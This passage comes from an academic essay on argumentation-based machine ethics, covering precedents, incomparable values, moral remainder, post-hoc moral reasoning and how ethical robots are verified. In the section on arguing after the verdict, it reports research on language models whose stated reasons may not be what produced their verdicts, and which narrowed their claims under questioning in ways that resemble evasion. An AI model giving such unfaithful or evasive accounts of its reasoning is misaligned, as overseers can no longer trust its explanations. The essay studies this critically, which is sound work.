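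This seems right for ethics. A court has authority to settle a question even when it settles it badly, and people rely on its decisions when they sign contracts and plan their affairs. But nobody has a duty to repeat a moral mistake that a hospital committee made last year. Looser precedents also settle fewer questions, though. If two committees had judged the same facts differently, their decisions would yield two opposing arguments, and unless something else favoured one of them, the robot would be as undecided as it was at 10:02.

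The cases also need verdicts, and in ethics these often come from intuition. In *Moral Consistency Reasoning Reconsidered*, Paulo (2019) describes the usual idea that a particular case elicits a moral intuition, which is a defeasible reason to believe its content. He criticises most supporters of the method for saying little about how they resolve inconsistencies or abstract principles from individual judgements, and proposes a procedure for doing so. With precedents, the moral judgement therefore comes from the people who judged the cases rather than from someone writing a rule.

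### Values without a common scale

Some values may not be comparable. Suppose the robot has promised to read to one lonely patient and to carry a message from another to her estranged brother, but has time for only one. A designer might think that neither act is better and that they are not equally good. If they were equally good, five extra minutes of reading would make reading the better choice, but few people would expect so small an improvement to settle the matter.

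In *Defeasible Reasoning and Moral Dilemmas*, Koons and Seung (1997) describe a model of ethics that they trace to Aristotle and find in both utilitarians and Kantians. In this model, ethical truth is consistent and completely determinate, and particular ethical truths follow from exceptionless principles. Argumentation abandons the exceptionless principles, but the policies in MAPEC and the aircraft keep some of the determinacy because they use complete orders, in which any two principles are equally grave or one is graver than the other.

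The best reply is to allow a partial order, which leaves some pairs unranked. In a value-based framework, two opposing arguments with incomparable values defeat each other, and each can belong to its own preferred extension. If the designer ranks the longer reading above the shorter one and leaves both unranked against the message, the extra five minutes rightly change nothing. The framework can therefore represent incomparable values without assigning them false numbers, but it doesn't determine which promise the robot should keep.

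Horty offers two accounts of what an agent ought to do in such a conflict. On the first, the agent ought to do anything that at least one acceptable scenario supports, so the robot ought to read and also ought to take the message, though it cannot do both. On the second, it is obliged to do only what every acceptable scenario supports, so the robot ought to do one or the other. Thomason thinks Horty has shown both accounts to be viable, but notes that neither suits an agent forming a plan. Such an agent has to commit to something specific, and what all the possible plans have in common may not be a coherent plan.

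### What a defeated argument leaves behind

The philosopher Bernard Williams argued that when two obligations conflict, acting on one does not cancel the other. Someone who breaks a promise for a good reason may rightly regret it and may owe the other person something, and philosophers call this regret or debt a moral remainder.

Dung's frameworks do not represent what an agent still owes after one duty overrides another. Suppose helping has priority over delivering, so the robot stops for the visitor and the gloves arrive late. Here B, the argument for helping, defeats A, the argument for delivering. Now suppose the shape on the floor is a dropped coat. An argument that it is a coat defeats B, and the robot carries on. A in the first case and B in the second have the same status, since both are outside the accepted set. But the robot owes the ward an explanation for the late gloves, and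 owes nobody anything for leaving a coat on the floor.

Structured argumentation can recover the difference, because it records how an argument was defeated. The coat defeated B because B's data were false. A was defeated only on priority, so its data and warrant were intact and the promise still counted for something. Similarly, in Horty's account, a default defeated by a stronger one still supplies a reason, whereas an excluded default supplies none. A designer could add a rule that whenever an argument from a promise is defeated only on priority, the robot must tell the person who was relying on the promise and make up the loss where it can.

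The rule would also need a distinction drawn by Sartor, a legal theorist who analyses defeasible reasoning, between conditions that support a conclusion only in combination and reasons that each support it independently. Deliberately misdirecting a driver, for instance, is wrong because it is a lie and also because it harms the driver. If a robot misdirected someone to prevent a greater harm, an apology for the inconvenience would cover only one of the two wrongs. The record would have to keep both arguments to show what the robot owed.

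None of this amounts to regret, which is an attitude rather than a log entry. Williams thought a person who felt nothing after breaking such a promise would lack something, and an argumentation framework cannot supply it. For a delivery robot, the debt probably matters most, because the ward needs to know when the gloves will arrive.

### Arguing after the verdict

A different objection comes from psychology. Jonathan Haidt proposed in 2001 that moral judgements usually come from quick intuitions and that people then look for reasons to defend them. In interviews, he and his colleagues told people about a brother and sister who have sex once, use contraception, keep it secret and come to no harm. Many people called it wrong, gave reasons that the story had already ruled out, and kept to their verdict after running out of reasons. If moral judgement works this way, a model made of arguments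 represents only the reasons people give afterwards and leaves out the intuitions that caused the judgement.

Edward Royzman and other psychologists later found that many people did not believe the story's assurance that nobody would come to harm. These people did have a reason for their verdict, and in argumentation terms they were undermining the data. This weakens the interviews as an example, but not the general point that people often reach a verdict before they find reasons for it.

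Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber accept much of the evidence but explain it differently. They argue that reasoning evolved for persuading others and evaluating what they say. On their account, people reasoning alone tend to find arguments for views they already hold and are easily satisfied with them, but they are more demanding of other people's arguments. Discussion can therefore correct mistakes they would miss alone. The supporting evidence includes logic puzzles that most people fail alone and many groups solve. These puzzles have a right answer that one member can demonstrate to the rest, so they are weaker evidence that discussion corrects mistakes in moral disputes. The two positions are also closer than they look, since Haidt allowed that other people's reasons can change someone's intuitions.

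The objection applies to some artificial agents more than others. The aircraft's ranking produces its choice, so its stated reason is the real one. A language model may write its reasons after reaching a verdict, or alongside it, so those reasons may not be what produced the verdict. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) reports an experiment that asked language models critical questions about their own moral arguments. The models defended themselves easily and stayed on the point. Yet the same models failed tests of whether their moral verdicts were coherent in separate research by Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, so a model can evidently defend a verdict well even if its verdicts are inconsistent.

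Under questioning, the models tended to narrow their claims, usually without withdrawing the original versions, and rarely switched positions. The scoring method recorded the narrowing but could not distinguish a justified concession from an evasion, because the difference is moral rather than structural. A person would have to read the transcript and decide which it was.

Haidt's objection also applies to models whose reasons do produce their choices, because people supplied the inputs. An ethicist who judges that warning a patient is better than notifying an overseer may be reporting an intuition, and the principle learned from that judgement then makes it look like a calculation. A designer who writes the arguments on both sides probably does not believe one side and will not try very hard to defend it. Mercier and Sperber's account suggests asking people who disagree to attack each other's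 arguments instead, which should produce better ones. This is close to Goguen's picture of proof, in which one person presents and another checks.

### Good structure, bad premises

Suppose that under a hospital's code, the duty to help visitors covers only people with insurance, and the fallen visitor has none. This gives argument W, which undercuts B just as the nurse's arrival did. The grounded extension, correctly calculated, is {A, W}, so the robot drives on.

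Because argumentation makes the wicked premise explicit, anyone who reads the record can find W and attack it, which would be much harder if the preference were hidden in a trained network. But this helps only if someone who objects to W and has the standing to change it reads the record. The robot's designers could also make W a strict rule with an undisputed factual premise, and then no argument inside the system could attack it.

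Almpani and colleagues write that the goal is to show that an agent acts for the right reasons, not that it always does the moral thing. But a proof in MAPEC can establish only that the agent's reasons conform to the code. It cannot show whether the code contains the right reasons, which is the question in the case of the uninsured visitor.

Missing arguments are harder to deal with than bad ones, because a reader who inspects the framework can find a bad argument but cannot see that one is missing. As Sartor observes, a defeasible inference relies on the absence of information as well as on its presence. Under Dung's definitions, if a new argument Y attacks an argument X in the grounded extension and nothing attacks Y, then Y enters the extension and X leaves it. Any accepted argument can be rejected in this way, however many attacks it has already survived.

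A strict rule with undisputed premises protects its conclusion from new arguments of this kind, whether or not they are good.

### When stakeholders have approved the values

One response to bad premises is to ask the people affected for their values and have them approve the result. Some researchers claim that a system built this way is correct by construction and needs no further checking. Dennis and Fisher reject that claim, citing their smart home system, which would not evacuate people at night because it classed turning on the lamps as a bad means to a good end.

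Whether the model forbids an action can depend on how its causal links are drawn, even when the stated values stay the same. In the model, one fact causes another if reversing the first would also reverse the second. Lit lamps cause people to see, which lets them leave, which makes them safe. If "the lamps are lit" is reversed, nobody reaches safety, so the lamps are a means, and their value of −1 makes them a forbidden one. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a further consequence of the lamps being lit, and attaching the −1 to that instead. If "electricity is used" is reversed in the model, people can still see, so the use of electricity is a side effect and the objection to the means disappears. Safety still has a value of 10, electricity use has a value of −1, and the total is still 9, so a stakeholder who had approved both numbers would have approved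 them in either version.

Dennis and Fisher's simplified example has another problem, which people who care about fire safety could easily miss when reading it. Their conditions require an action to have at least one intended consequence with a value above zero. The intended consequence of evacuating is that people leave the house, but the value of 10 is assigned to people being safe, which the example does not list as intended. If outcomes without a stated value count as zero, the house would not evacuate in daylight either.

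Dennis and Fisher conclude that designers need two kinds of check. One establishes that the program follows its ethical rules. In an earlier project, a robot had to choose where to intercept a person walking towards danger, and it ranked the options by Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. A model checker tested every combination of rankings for two or three options and confirmed that the robot broke the law about protecting itself only when every alternative broke a law about protecting or obeying people. This showed that the program followed Asimov's laws, but did not establish whether a robot should follow them.

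The other kind of check tests whether the rules are right by running scenarios with a known answer, such as a fire in the smart home at night. It works only where people already agree on the answer, and for many dilemmas they don't. The check would also be worth repeating after small changes. Nallur notes that a typing error in the code of one robot built on Asimov's laws could have reversed the robot's priorities.

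Values can also change after the stakeholders have approved them. Dennis and Fisher imagine a system that learns its users' preferences over time, writes them down as explicit rules, and then tests itself against standard scenarios and reports any conflict. A ward that always rewarded punctuality might teach the delivery robot to prioritise delivering gloves on time over helping people. Testing the robot on the scenario of the fallen visitor would reveal this, but someone still has to choose the standard scenarios, and the robot would pass if they left that one out.

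### A theory of morality or a record of reasons

These objections affect two easily confused claims differently. The first is that morality consists of arguments, so an act is right if the argument for it survives every attack. The second is that arguments are a useful record of moral reasons, which people can inspect and correct.

Some moral philosophy comes close to the stronger claim. Toulmin argued in 1950 that moral conduct needs good reasons and no deeper foundation, and Scanlon's contractualism makes wrongness depend on what people could reasonably reject. But both views rely on a standard for judging reasons, and Dung's definitions contain none, since they treat every argument as a point with arrows attached. The argument about insurance survives every attack in its framework, yet leaving the visitor on the floor is still wrong. A supporter of the stronger claim could answer that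 the relevant framework contains every argument anyone could reasonably make. That would deal with the insured and the uninsured alike, but deciding which arguments are reasonable would then require moral judgement, and no robot will ever have that framework.

The weaker claim is compatible with particularism, since a record of the reasons in one case need not generalise to the next. It is also compatible with Haidt's view that the verdict comes before the reasons, provided that people can use the record to challenge the verdict afterwards. To account for moral remainder, the record must also keep the losing arguments and how they lost.

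We can't assume that such a record helps without testing it, since the smart home's values and causal rules were all explicit and its designers still missed the consequence. The experiments on these models measured agreement with ethicists, accuracy on factual questions or conformity to a set of rules. A direct test would be to give reviewers a batch of the robot's decisions, some of them wrong, and compare how many errors they found with and without the arguments.
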